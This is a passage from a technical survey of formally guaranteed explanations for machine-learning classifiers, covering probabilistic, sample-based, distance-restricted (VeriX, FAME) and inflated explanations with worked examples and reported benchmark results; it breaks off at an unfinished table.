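The vertical bar means "given that". Izza and colleagues assume that the features are independent and that all their values are equally likely, so the probability is simply the share of matching inputs that receive the same class. With δ = 1, the definition is that of a sufficient set. These are some of the shares for the instance (0, 0, 1, 1) in the running example:

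| Features fixed | Matching inputs | Of these, in class 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | 10 | 0.625 |
| {4} | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
| {3} | 8 | 7 | 0.875 |
| {1, 3} | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| {3, 4} | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Fixing another feature can lower the probability of class 1. Fixing x₃ leaves eight inputs, all in class 1 except (0, 0, 1, 0). Fixing x₁ as well removes four inputs, all in class 1, so the exception is now one of four. Fixing x₂ too makes it one of two. A sufficient set has no exceptions, so it stays sufficient when more features are fixed.

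Because of this lack of monotonicity, the deletion algorithm, which never revisits a decision, can keep a feature that it doesn't need. Suppose that δ is 0.8 and the algorithm tries the features in the order 4, 1, 2, 3. Releasing feature 4 would leave {1, 2, 3}, with a probability of 0.5, so the algorithm keeps feature 4. It then releases features 1 and 2, which leaves {3, 4}. Releasing feature 3 would leave {4}, with a probability of 0.75, so the algorithm keeps feature 3 and stops. But {3} alone has a probability of 0.875, so feature 4 was needed only while features 1 and 2 were fixed.

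A second pass would drop feature 4, but a program may have to examine every subset to be sure that no smaller set meets the threshold. The result also depends on the order of the features. With the order 3, 2, 1, 4, the program ends with {1, 4}, which is larger than {3} even though none of its own smaller subsets reaches 0.8.

The problem seems mild in practice. Izza and colleagues sort the features by how much removing each one lowers the probability, starting with the smallest drop. In the running example, this leaves feature 4 until last and avoids the first mistake. In their tests on decision trees, at least 96 percent of the results for every dataset and threshold had no smaller subset that met the threshold.

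The program also has to compute the probabilities. For a decision tree, it can count the matching inputs on each path and add up the counts. This is too slow for larger models, so Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, estimate them instead. For random forests, they draw random inputs that match the fixed features and record how often the class stays the same. By a standard bound, 738 samples are enough for one estimate to be within 0.05 of the true value with 95 percent confidence. For binarized neural networks, in which the hidden neurons output only −1 or 1, they use a program that approximately counts the solutions of a logical formula. In both cases, the explanation allows exceptions, and the estimate of how many there are could be wrong.

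The two studies report how much shorter the explanations become. The sizes below are averages, and the last column gives the average share of matching inputs that keep the prediction:

| Classifier | Dataset | Features in a sufficient reason | δ | Features in a probabilistic explanation | Share that keeps the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Spambase | 7.5 | 0.90 | 2.4 | 92% |
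| Decision tree | Letter | 8.2 | 0.90 | 7.8 | 98% |
| Random forest | German | 12.3 | 0.95 | 3.2 | 97% |
| Random forest | Ionosphere | 21.5 | 0.95 | 2.9 | 96% |
| Random forest | Parity5+5 | 6.8 | 0.95 | 6.4 | 99% |
| Binarized network | Digits 0 and 8 | 28.8 | 0.99 | 10.1 | not reported |

A loan officer can read three features far more easily than twelve, but how much explanations shrink varies widely. Three features out of 21 for Ionosphere is a large reduction, but for the decision trees, explanations for most datasets other than Spambase lost one feature or less at the same threshold. Explanations for parity problems hardly shrink at all, because the class depends on whether the number of 1s among certain features is odd, so leaving one of them free makes both classes equally likely. The shorter explanations can also take much longer to compute. For the network that distinguishes the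 digits 0 and 8, a sufficient reason took half a second on average, while a probabilistic explanation took almost six minutes, and 11 of the 100 attempts ran out of time.

The probability does not show where the exceptions are. In the running example, {3} has only one exception, (0, 0, 1, 0), which differs from the instance in x₄ alone. The probabilistic explanation leaves out feature 4, the only necessary feature of the prediction. An operator who sees only "x₃ = 1, 87.5 percent" would not suspect that changing x₄ reverses the decision. The figure measures how often inputs with x₃ = 1 get the same prediction as the instance, not how likely that prediction is to be correct.

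### Weights instead of a list

A list of features does not show how much each one raises or lowers the model's output. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) replace the list with a short sum of weighted features. In one of their examples, a model assigns an applicant an interest rate of 8 percent. The explanation is that a low debt-to-income ratio subtracts 3 percentage points and a short credit history adds 11. The weights must add up to exactly the model's output for the instance, and the user sets a limit *k* on the number of weights.

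Such an explanation applies to every input with the same weighted sum as the instance. These can include inputs where two of the listed features have changed and the changes cancel out. Koriche and colleagues define the relevance error as the average squared difference between the model's output for these inputs and its output for the instance. They scale it so that, for two classes, it equals the share of these inputs that receive the other class. A low relevance error therefore corresponds to a high δ.

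Minimizing this error exactly is infeasible for neural networks, since a program would have to choose the features and count exponentially many inputs for each choice. Koriche and colleagues instead minimize the fidelity error, the average squared gap between the weighted sum and the model's output, on a sample of altered copies of the instance. A parameter σ controls how similar the copies are to the original. Each feature changes with probability 0.5 at σ = 0 and about 0.27 at σ = 1. They prove that the relevance error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the fidelity error. For k = 5 weights, this factor is 32 at σ = 0 and 4.79 at σ = 1.

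An exact search for the best possible weights and a quick approximation were both tested on neural networks for 16 datasets, with five weights and σ = 1. LIME had a higher relevance error than the exact search on 15 datasets and tied on the other. On a credit approval dataset, the error was 4.3 percent for LIME and 0.7 percent for the exact search. On the Nomao dataset, it was 40.5 percent for LIME and 22.5 percent for the exact search, so even the exact search's explanation failed for more than a fifth of the inputs to which it applied. LIME is not designed to minimize this error, and its weights did not add up to the model's output in any of the 160 cases.

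The proven guarantees are much weaker than the measured results. For the Adult dataset, the theorem about the quick method would require on the order of 100 billion samples to guarantee a tolerance of 0.01 with 95 percent confidence. In the experiments, the error stopped falling after about 5,000 samples. Koriche and colleagues therefore observed good results at that sample size, but their theorem does not guarantee them. The error also depends on σ. Raising it from 0 to 1.75 cut the error on Adult to about a third of its original value without any change to the neural network, because the explanation had to fit a narrower range of inputs.

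### Which distribution?

Every probabilistic explanation depends on an assumption about which inputs are likely. The usual assumption is that all combinations are equally likely, so the objection about the pregnant man still applies. Under this assumption, half of all patients are men and half are pregnant, independently of each other, so a quarter are pregnant men. These pregnant men may no longer prevent a short explanation, because it can treat them as exceptions, but they still count in the calculation. Koriche and colleagues also assume that the features of the altered copies change independently, and leave a distribution that follows the real data to future work.

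An experiment by Izza and colleagues in 2022 shows how much the choice can matter. They ran Anchors on decision trees with its usual target of 95 percent, then measured how often its rules preserved the prediction, counting all combinations of feature values equally. On a dermatology dataset, rules built from the training data preserved the prediction for only 32.9 percent of matching inputs on average. With evenly distributed data instead, the figure rose to 87.2 percent, but the rules grew from 4.8 to 13.1 features.

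Izza and colleagues take these results as evidence that Anchors is imprecise. That is only partly fair, because a rule built for realistic patients may work well for them and fail on combinations that no patient has. But the distribution does not explain every failure, since the rules reached only about 32 percent on the Texture dataset with either kind of data.

The distribution can also change after someone has computed the explanation. In the running example, {3} fails only when x₁, x₂ and x₄ are all 0. If all values are equally likely, this happens in one matching input out of eight. If each of the three features later becomes 0 in nine inputs out of ten, still independently, it happens in 73 percent of matching inputs. The probability that the prediction stays the same then falls from 0.875 to 0.27, even though the classifier and the instance have not changed. The sufficient reason {3,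 4} holds without exception under any distribution. A bank that uses probabilistic explanations would therefore have to monitor its applicants and recompute the probabilities when their mix changes.

### Checking only a sample

A third way to narrow the guarantee is to check only the inputs in a sample. Cooper and Amgoud proposed this because their explanations under constraints were so hard to compute. It also works without access to the classifier's internals, which a company may want to keep secret and which a logical formula cannot always describe easily. If T is the sample, a set S of features is sufficient over the sample when

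∀x ∈ T: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S) → κ(x) = κ(v).

In 2025, Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*, gave a faster algorithm for finding such explanations. Only the inputs with a different class matter, and for each of them the program notes the features on which it differs from the instance. Suppose that a sample for the running example contains the instance (0, 0, 1, 1), two other inputs in class 1, namely (0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 0), and three inputs in class 0:

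| Input in class 0 | Features that differ from the instance |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 3, 4 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 4 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 3, 4 |

A set of features is sufficient over the sample if it contains at least one feature from every row. The deletion algorithm only has to count how many features in each row are still fixed, and it keeps a feature if releasing it would reduce any count to zero. This takes time proportional to the number of features times the number of inputs, while the earlier algorithm by Cooper and Amgoud took time proportional to the square of the number of features. Here, every row contains feature 4, so {4} is sufficient over the sample.

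A single new input can refute this. The input (1, 0, 0, 1) also has x₄ = 1, but the classifier assigns it to class 0. Adding it to the sample creates a row with features 1 and 3, and the sufficient reasons become {1, 4} and {3, 4}, the same as for the whole feature space. Marques-Silva and colleagues call sufficient reasons from a sample optimistic because more data can show that they need more features.

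Contrastive explanations from a sample are safer than sufficient reasons, since each is backed by an input in the sample that the classifier has put in another class. More data can show that fewer changes are enough to switch class, but it cannot change how that input was classified. A sample also never yields more contrastive explanations than it has inputs, whereas the number of sufficient reasons can still be exponential.

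Explanations from a sample can contradict each other. For the input (1, 0, 0, 0), which is in class 0, the values x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0 are sufficient over the sample. The new input (1, 0, 0, 1) matches both this explanation for class 0 and the explanation "x₄ = 1" for class 1. Cooper and Amgoud warn that explanations from samples lack a kind of global coherence. Two explanations that hold for the whole feature space cannot conflict in this way.

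A set of features can also look sufficient because the sample contains no other inputs with the same values. With dozens of features and a few thousand inputs, the instance may be the only input in the sample with a particular combination of five values. Those five features are then sufficient over the sample, even if the classifier gives a different result for inputs outside the sample that share those values. An operator should therefore see how many inputs in the sample matched the explanation, as well as that none of them was classified differently.

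The definition allows the classes to come from the classifier or from labels in a dataset, but with labels the result may explain the data instead of the classifier. Marques-Silva and colleagues give an example with seven labelled inputs and four features, in which {1} and {2, 4} are both sufficient over the sample. A decision tree trained on the same inputs tests only feature 1, so the tree has just one sufficient reason, {1}. When they add labels for the other nine possible inputs, {1} is no longer sufficient for the labels, while {2, 4} still is. The finding {2, 4} was therefore better for someone studying the subject, but irrelevant to an operator who has to work with the tree.

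Learning theory offers a more cautious way to use a sample. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) treats an explanation as a rule learned from examples. The rule's conditions are some of the instance's feature values, and its conclusion is the prediction. With high probability, a suitable learning algorithm finds a rule whose error rate on new inputs is close to the lowest that any such rule can achieve. Unlike a check that a rule has no exceptions in the sample, this guarantee covers inputs outside the sample, provided they come from the same distribution.

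## Guarantees that hold only near one input

A guarantee can also cover only the inputs within a fixed distance of the instance. A program proves that certain features determine the prediction for every input in that range. Unlike a probabilistic explanation, the guarantee allows no exceptions within the range, and unlike a check on a sample, it covers every input there. Limiting the distance let researchers explain neural networks with hundreds or thousands of neurons, whereas proofs over the whole feature space could handle only a few dozen.

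### Three meanings of "local"

Researchers use "local" in three senses. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) calls ordinary sufficient reasons "locally-defined" because each one explains a single instance, although its guarantee covers the whole feature space. Marques-Silva later used "localized" for an explanation whose guarantee covers only a region around the instance. People call LIME local because it fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs near the instance, but it gives no guarantee, even there.

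All three are possible for the instance (0, 0, 1, 1) in the running example:

| What is local | Explanation | Inputs that the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| The question | x₁ = 0 and x₄ = 1 force class 1 | All four inputs with these values |
| The guarantee | x₄ = 1 forces class 1 if at most one feature changes | The instance and three of its neighbors |
| The approximation | x₄ has a weight of 1 and the other features 0 | None |

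The weights in the last row come from fitting a linear model to the instance and the four inputs that differ from it in one feature. The model happens to match the classifier on all five, but the fitting procedure does not prove this. With dozens of features, the model would usually be fitted to only a sample of the inputs that differ in one feature.

The two guarantees in the table cover four inputs each, so the shorter explanation is no more general than the longer one. The shorter explanation applies to (1, 0, 1, 1), where x₁ has changed, but not to (0, 1, 0, 1), which differs from the instance in two features.

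### Distance-restricted explanations

Huang and Marques-Silva add one condition to the definition of a sufficient set. If ε is the chosen radius, a set S of features is sufficient within that radius when

∀x ∈ F: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S, and ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε) → κ(x) = κ(v).

Here, ‖x − v‖ is the distance between x and the instance v. A distance-restricted explanation is a set of features that meets this condition and contains no superfluous feature. The distance can be the number of features that differ, the largest difference in any one feature, or the sum of the differences.

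Suppose distance is the number of changed features. At radius 1, the instance (0, 0, 1, 1) has four neighbors, and only (0, 0, 1, 0) belongs to class 0. Fixing x₄ = 1 excludes that neighbor, so {4} is sufficient for class 1. Radius 2 also includes (1, 0, 0, 1), which has x₄ = 1 but belongs to class 0, so {4} is no longer sufficient.

The result changes at radius 2 because a second contrastive explanation comes within range. With this distance, a contrastive explanation is within range exactly when its number of features is at most the radius. The instance has two contrastive explanations, {4} and {1, 3}, and only {4} is within range at radius 1. Huang and Marques-Silva proved that the hitting-set duality holds at every radius, so {4} is the only sufficient reason at radius 1, and {1, 4} and {3, 4} are the sufficient reasons at radius 2. These two are also the sufficient reasons for the whole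 feature space, because neither contrastive explanation has more than two features.

A set that is sufficient at one radius is also sufficient at every smaller radius, because the smaller region contains no new inputs. The smallest explanation therefore never gets larger as the radius shrinks.

The number of explanations is less predictable. Huang and Marques-Silva describe a classifier with two features between 0 and 1 that puts the instance (1, 1) in class 1, and they measure distance by the largest change in any feature. At radius 0.5, reaching another class requires changing both features, so each feature on its own is a sufficient reason. At radius 1, changing either feature to 0 is enough to change the class, so the only sufficient reason is the two features together. The number of sufficient reasons falls from two to one, although they state that it never falls as the radius grows.

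### Explanations from robustness tests

A classifier is robust at an instance if every input within a given radius receives the same class as the instance. An input within that radius that receives a different class is an adversarial example. Many research groups have built tools that search for adversarial examples or prove that none exist, and these tools have competed in regular contests since 2020.

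Huang and Marques-Silva noticed that each step of the deletion algorithm is the same problem with some features fixed. In the running example at radius 1, the program releases features 1, 2 and 3 in turn, and the robustness tool proves each time that no adversarial example exists. When the program also releases feature 4, the tool returns the adversarial example (0, 0, 1, 0). The program therefore fixes feature 4 again and reports {4}, having made one robustness query per feature.

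Any robustness tool works if it can hold chosen features fixed, reports only genuine adversarial examples, and always finds one if one exists. The last condition often fails because the tool runs out of time. The program then keeps the feature, as if the tool had found an adversarial example. The final set is still sufficient, but it may contain unnecessary features.

Queries about a neural network are easier to answer over a small region because many neurons stay on or off throughout it, which leaves the solver fewer combinations to rule out. Huang and Marques-Silva tested the method on 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Each had 300 neurons in six layers, while earlier exact methods had handled about 20 neurons. Computing explanations took longer at a radius of 0.1 than at 0.05. Each explanation needed five queries because these networks have only five input features, while an explanation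 for an image can require hundreds.

### VeriX: one pixel at a time

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, applied the method to images. Their program, VeriX, works as follows:

1. It alters each pixel on its own, measures the effect on the network's confidence, and sorts the pixels from least to most sensitive.
2. It takes the next pixel and lets it vary within the radius, together with all the pixels it has already released. The remaining pixels stay fixed.
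3. It asks Marabou, a program that verifies neural networks, whether the prediction can change.
4. If the prediction cannot change, VeriX releases the pixel. Otherwise it adds the pixel to the explanation and saves the altered image that Marabou found.
5. It returns to step 2 until it has tried every pixel.

In the paper's nine-pixel example, VeriX goes through the pixels in order, keeps 4, 5 and 8 as the explanation, and releases the rest. For each kept pixel, it also gives an altered image that the network classifies differently.

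Wu and colleagues tested VeriX on handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and traffic signs of 32 × 32. The digit network had two hidden layers of ten neurons and was 92 percent accurate. The traffic-sign network had two small convolutional layers, which scan an image with filters, followed by a layer of 20 neurons. It distinguished ten kinds of sign with 94 percent accuracy. The radius, which is the largest change allowed in any pixel, was 5 percent of the brightness range for digits and 0.5 percent for signs.

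| Images | Method | Pixels in explanation | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | VeriX | 181 | 175 |
| Digits | VeriX, random order | 294 | 157 |
| Digits | Anchors | 495 | 13 |
| Digits | LIME | 433 | 9 |
| Signs | VeriX | 357 | 854 |
| Signs | VeriX, random order | 384 | 814 |
| Signs | Anchors | 558 | 26 |
| Signs | LIME | 453 | 8 |

Sorting the pixels by sensitivity shortened the digit explanations by more than a third. Many of the remaining pixels were in the black background. For a "2", VeriX kept pixels on the left and in the middle, apparently because white pixels there could turn the digit into a "0" or a "3". A person who looks only at the white strokes would miss this part of the network's behavior.

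Wu and colleagues also report that VeriX's explanations were 100 percent robust, while only 37 of 100 Anchors explanations for digits and 15 of 100 for signs held under 1,000 alterations. This comparison favors VeriX because its guarantee covers only changes of at most 5 percent in each pixel, whereas the alterations for Anchors replaced the background with other images. The experiment does not show whether a VeriX explanation would hold with a new background.

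Larger networks took much longer. At a radius of 3 percent, explanations for a convolutional network took an average of 83 minutes for a digit and 3.6 hours for a traffic sign. Wu and colleagues then replaced the exact search with a faster tool that only computes bounds on each neuron's output, which let them explain a traffic-sign network with about 106,000 neurons in 2.4 hours. When the bounds are too loose to settle a query, VeriX keeps the pixel in the explanation. The explanations therefore remain sufficient but include more pixels, increasing from 181 to 331 for the small digit network.

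### FAME: many pixels at once

VeriX has to test pixels in sequence, and its result depends on their order. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that releases many pixels together and needs no order for most of the process.

A program cannot test each feature separately and release all those that pass. In the running example at radius 2, releasing either feature 1 or feature 3 alone is safe, but releasing both allows (1, 0, 0, 1), which belongs to class 0.

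FAME solves this problem with a budget. For each rival class *i*, it computes an upper bound on how far the rival's score could exceed that of the predicted class. The bound has a fixed part b*ᵢ*, which is negative if the predicted class is safely ahead, and a cost c*ᵢⱼ* for each feature *j* that may vary. Releasing a whole set A of features is safe if

b*ᵢ* + Σ c*ᵢⱼ* ≤ 0 for every rival class *i*,

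where the sum covers all the features in A. The costs must therefore stay within a budget of −b*ᵢ* for each rival. In an example from the paper, there are two rivals, with budgets of 10 and 20:

| Feature | Cost for rival 1 | Cost for rival 2 | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

FAME starts with feature 3, which takes up the smallest share of its tightest budget. Feature 1 comes next and brings the totals to 5 and 11. Feature 2 would raise the total for rival 1 to 12, over the budget of 10, so feature 2 stays fixed.

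The bounds become looser as more features vary. FAME therefore starts by limiting how many can vary at once, tries different limits, and releases the largest batch it finds. It then recomputes the bounds with those features free and repeats until it can release no more batches. Finally, it tests the remaining features individually. Because the bounds are only approximate, the result may still contain unnecessary features. VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX that tests groups of pixels, can remove them with exact queries.

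Boumazouza and colleagues compared the methods on up to 100 images for each of four networks, leaving out images for which the prediction was robust. The radius was 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for signs. Each cell gives the average number of features in the explanation and the average time:

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 (14 s) | 225 (9 s) | 224 (14 s) |
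| Digits, convolutional | 160 (57 s) | 122 (6 s) | 114 (34 s) |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 (56 s) | 333 (5 s) | 333 (9 s) |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 (185 s) | 322 (7 s) | 322 (138 s) |

FAME was faster on all four networks but produced smaller explanations on only three, so the paper's claim that its explanations are consistently smaller is slightly too strong. The networks were tiny by current standards, with at most 20 neurons in any fully connected hidden layer.

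A harder test used ResNet-2B, a network with five convolutional layers that sorts 32 × 32 pixel color photographs into ten classes, and a radius of 2/255, less than 1 percent of the brightness range. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory. A single pass of FAME released fewer than six of the 1,024 pixels on average. Repeated passes released 476 and took about 32 minutes on a powerful graphics processor. The paper reports a lower average of 241 for the full procedure, probably because that average covers a different set of images. In both cases, the guarantee required more than half the photograph to stay unchanged, and it covered only changes to the rest that were too small for a person to see.

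Other methods have reached similar networks. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) reports explanations for ResNet and Inception networks, two well-known designs for image recognition, in under 70 seconds. The networks classified handwritten digits, and the radii were much larger, at 25/255 and 55/255. But *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) states that the necessary queries "do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models". Restricting proofs to the area around one input has extended them from toy networks to small and medium-sized ones, but not to the largest networks in use.

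### What a small radius leaves out

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) measured how much shorter explanations become on tabular data when the guarantee is local. It used neural additive models, which add up the outputs of small networks that each take one feature as input, and extended them with a small network for every pair of features. One of these models predicts heart disease from 13 features and was right for 85 percent of the 61 test patients. The study explained the model's predictions twice, once at a radius of 0.1 and once over the whole admissible space, in which each continuous feature can take any value within its range in the training data.

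| Inputs that the guarantee covers | Share of features in explanation | Number of features | Seconds | Patients explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a radius of 0.1 | 29.1% | 3.8 | 131 | 61 of 61 |
| Whole admissible space | 61.2% | 8.0 | 303 | 60 of 61 |

The local explanation gives a doctor about four features to read on average, while a guarantee for all admissible patients requires eight. The additional features can alter the prediction, but only if they change by more than the radius allows. An ordinary deletion algorithm showed a similar increase, from 27.1 to 53.5 percent, although it ran out of time for at least ten patients in each setting.

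The radius is very small in medical terms. Refaeli and colleagues rescaled the continuous features so that one unit equals one standard deviation, a measure of how much patients typically differ. If the standard deviation of age is nine years, a radius of 0.1 covers a difference of less than eleven months. The comparison also varied the range of only the five continuous features, so it may understate how much is lost by restricting all 13.

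The exact percentages depend on a simplification that makes the computation feasible. When two of the small networks share a feature, the method lets that feature have a different value in each. Suppose one network outputs −2 when the feature is 0 and 3 when it is 1, while the other outputs 3 and −2. The true total is 1 in both cases, but the method also allows a total of −4, which is impossible. Its explanations are always sufficient, but they can include features that a more exact method would drop.

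Boumazouza and colleagues write that explanation size is "inversely related" to the radius, which seems to contradict these results. Their reason is that larger radii produce looser bounds, but looser bounds would make explanations longer, as Refaeli and colleagues found.

### Robust predictions have empty explanations

If no input within the radius has a different class, the program can release every feature, and the explanation is the empty set. In the running example, all four neighbors of the input (0, 1, 1, 1) belong to class 1, so its explanation at radius 1 is empty. Over the whole feature space, the same prediction has four sufficient reasons: {1, 2}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}.

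The empty set is a correct and even strong answer, because the prediction stays the same under any small change to the input, even with no features held fixed. But it does not show the operator what the prediction depends on. This method therefore explains the most stable predictions least, and training a network to resist adversarial examples will produce more such predictions.

Researchers treat an empty explanation as a sign that the radius is too small. Wu and colleagues say that a meaningful explanation then requires a larger radius. The algorithm in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) first checks for adversarial examples. If there are none, it reports that the radius is too small and stops. It would help an operator more to report that the prediction is robust up to that radius and then give an explanation at a larger one.

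An explanation can change abruptly from empty to useful as the radius grows. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with two features in which the class changes when x₁ rises past about 0.695. For an instance with x₁ = 0, changing only the radius from 0.5 to 0.7 changes the explanation from empty to {1}.

Izza and Marques-Silva also prove that a classifier with real-valued features cannot be robust at every input, however small the radius, unless it always gives the same answer. On a line between two inputs with different classes, the class has to change somewhere, and any region around that point contains both classes. In their example, the training point closest to the threshold is 0.7, so a check of the training data would find robustness up to a radius of 0.0054. An input at the threshold is not robust at all. They conclude that certifying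 robustness is futile, which is true of certificates for all inputs at once. A proof for one instance remains valid, but each new patient or applicant needs a separate proof.

### Choosing the radius and the distance

The radius determines what an explanation contains. In one of Wu and colleagues' images of a "0", every pixel is irrelevant at a radius of 1 percent, while at a very large radius few are. They suggest a color map that shows the largest radius at which each pixel is irrelevant, and leave the choice of radius to the user. Huang and Marques-Silva say the choice depends on how many inputs the explanation is meant to cover, but neither group gives a specific radius that a doctor or loan officer could use.

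A program can at least find the radius at which a prediction stops being robust. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes the usual method, a binary search that tests one radius, then a larger or smaller one depending on the result. The same search could find how far from the input an explanation remains valid if the explanation's features are held fixed. In the running example, it would find that {4} holds up to radius 1 and {3, 4} holds at any distance.

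Whether a set of features is sufficient depends on the measure of distance as well as the radius. In an example from Huang and Marques-Silva, an input belongs to class 1 when x₁ is between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃. The instance is (1, 1, 1), and with x₁ fixed at 1, the class changes only if x₂ + x₃ exceeds 4. If distance is the sum of all changes, feature 1 alone is sufficient at radius 1.5, because x₂ + x₃ can reach only 3.5. If distance is the largest single change, feature 1 is not sufficient at the same radius, because x₂ and x₃ can both rise to 2.5, giving a sum of 5.

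Categorical features cause a more serious problem. Suppose a bank codes whether an applicant has defaulted before as 0 or 1 and applies a radius of 0.1 to every feature. Default history cannot change within that radius, so it will never appear in an explanation, even if the classifier refuses everyone who has defaulted. The same would happen to a protected characteristic such as sex. The distance measure has to allow such features to change category, for instance by counting the number of features that change.

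The guarantee's local scope weakens one of Wu and colleagues' arguments for VeriX. They imagine a skin-disease model that gives different diagnoses to patients with similar lesions but different skin tones. They suggest that VeriX could reveal this bias by including skin tone in the explanation. That works only if the radius is large enough to include a patient with another skin tone. With a smaller radius, the explanation would omit skin tone and still have a valid proof.

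The distance between two images' pixel values often doesn't match how different the images look to people. Moving a handwritten digit one pixel to the left barely alters its appearance, but some pixels on its edges switch from black to white, a much larger change than a radius of 5 percent allows. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover this harmless shift, although it covers many patterns of faint noise that may never occur in real images.

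A VeriX guarantee can cover a change in lighting only if the explanation is empty, because the guarantee requires the pixels in the explanation to keep their exact values and a change in lighting alters the whole image. Wu and colleagues also applied VeriX to a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. They nevertheless conclude from the 5 percent radius that modest disturbances, such as a change in brightness due to the weather, will not compromise taxiing.

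### Cases just outside the radius

An operator may remember the explanation "x₄ = 1" and apply it to the next case, even if that case lies outside the radius where the guarantee holds. In the running example, eight inputs have x₄ = 1. The four within radius 1 of the instance all belong to class 1, but two of the four outside it belong to class 0, so the explanation is right only half the time there. Experiments would be needed to find out how readily people make this mistake.

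It is also harder to see whether a local explanation applies. An operator using the sufficient reason {1, 4} has to check only x₁ and x₄. To use {4} at radius 1, the operator has to compare all four features with those of the original instance, including the three that the explanation leaves out. Software can make this comparison easily, but a person who has only the short explanation cannot.

The operator already knows the prediction for the original case, so the guarantee is mainly useful if some of the data might be slightly wrong, such as a blood pressure reading that is off by a few points. If the radius matches the known error of the instruments, a local explanation identifies the values worth measuring again, because errors of that size in the other values cannot change the prediction. This use requires no assumption about distant inputs.

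The best defense of local guarantees is that heuristic explanations are usually local too, but have no definite boundary. LIME, for example, lists weights without giving the distance at which they stop describing the classifier. A distance-restricted explanation has a boundary that anyone can check, and software can warn the operator when a new case lies outside it. Covering more of the feature space would require many such explanations.

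This advantage disappears if the interface shows the features without the radius. The claim "These four features determine the prediction" is false for many of the heart patients unless it includes the condition that every other measurement stays within a tenth of a standard deviation of this patient's value. A doctor would need those limits in years and units of blood pressure.

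## From single explanations to the whole model

A sufficient reason describes only the inputs that match it, even though it has no radius. These inputs are its coverage. In the running example, {1, 4} covers the four inputs with x₁ = 0 and x₄ = 1, and {3, 4} covers the four with x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1. Two inputs match both reasons, so the reasons together cover six of the 16 inputs. Four of the other ten also belong to class 1.

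Neither reason includes feature 2, so changing x₂ does not change the class of any of those six inputs, although it can change the class of others. For any classifier, if a collection of proved explanations covers the whole feature space and none of them includes a certain feature, the classifier ignores that feature, because changing it never takes an input outside the explanation that covers it. The conclusions people can draw about a whole model therefore depend on how much of the feature space the explanations cover.

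When features are numerical, a single explanation usually covers almost none of the feature space. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025), in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)*, give the example of a patient whose height of 1.82 m and weight of 90 kg guarantee a prediction of disease. This explanation does not guarantee the prediction for someone who is 1.81 m tall, and its coverage as a share of a continuous feature space is zero.

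### Widening an explanation

An inflated explanation replaces each value in a sufficient reason with a set of values. If E*ᵢ* is the set for feature *i*, the guarantee becomes

∀x ∈ F: (xᵢ ∈ Eᵢ for every i in S) → κ(x) = κ(v).

Each set contains the instance's own value, and adding any further value would break the guarantee. The program in *Delivering Inflated Explanations* builds the sets one feature at a time. It adds a value and uses a solver to check whether the class can now change. If it can, the program removes the value. One of the paper's examples is a classifier that predicts accident risk from three age groups and six car colors. For a young adult with a red car, the sufficient reason contains both features and covers one of the 18 combinations. The inflated explanation, "young adult or senior, with a red, blue, green or black car", covers all eight combinations that the classifier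 classifies as risky.

Inflation cannot help with yes-or-no features, because a second value would free the feature completely. With numerical features, the result depends on the order. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose credit card debt and car loan add up to at most $10,000. Each debt can be anything from $0 to $10,000, and the applicant owes $1,000 on each. If the program widens the card debt first, it can go up to $9,000, which leaves no room to raise the car loan above $1,000. Other methods share the room differently:

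| Explanation | Condition that guarantees approval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason | Both debts exactly $1,000 | 0% |
| Inflated, card debt first | Card at most $9,000, car at most $1,000 | 9% |
| Inflated in two rounds | Card at most $7,000, car at most $3,000 | 21% |
| Most general | Each debt at most $5,000 | 25% |
| Space explanation | Total at most $10,000 | 50% |

Rocha Filho, da Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026) present the two-round method in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*. Their program solves an optimization problem to find the nearest value at which the class could change, rather than moving a bound in small steps, and stops just short of that value. The first round widens each range by only part of the available room, half in the example above, and the second widens each range as far as it will go.

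Coverage here is the number of cases in the dataset that match an explanation. For small neural networks, the second round raised the average from 25 to 34 cases on a banknote dataset with four features. The largest relative gain was 73 percent, on a glass dataset with nine features, where the average rose only from 1.5 to 2.5 cases. On the five datasets with 13 to 34 features, an explanation covered between 1.00 and 1.07 cases on average, including the case it explained, with or without the second round.

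### The most general explanation

Izza and colleagues look for the explanation with the largest coverage. They measure coverage by multiplying the shares of each feature's range that the explanation allows, as in the table above. The search uses two solvers. The first finds the largest set of ranges around the instance that avoids every counterexample found so far, starting with the whole feature space. The second searches that set for a new counterexample. The search ends when the second solver proves that the set contains none. This set is the largest valid explanation because every larger candidate contained a counterexample.

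The number of rounds can grow exponentially, but the method worked on random forests and boosted trees for all 12 datasets in the tests. These are the average coverages for six of them:

| Dataset | Features | Forest, inflated | Forest, most general | Boosted trees, inflated | Boosted trees, most general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
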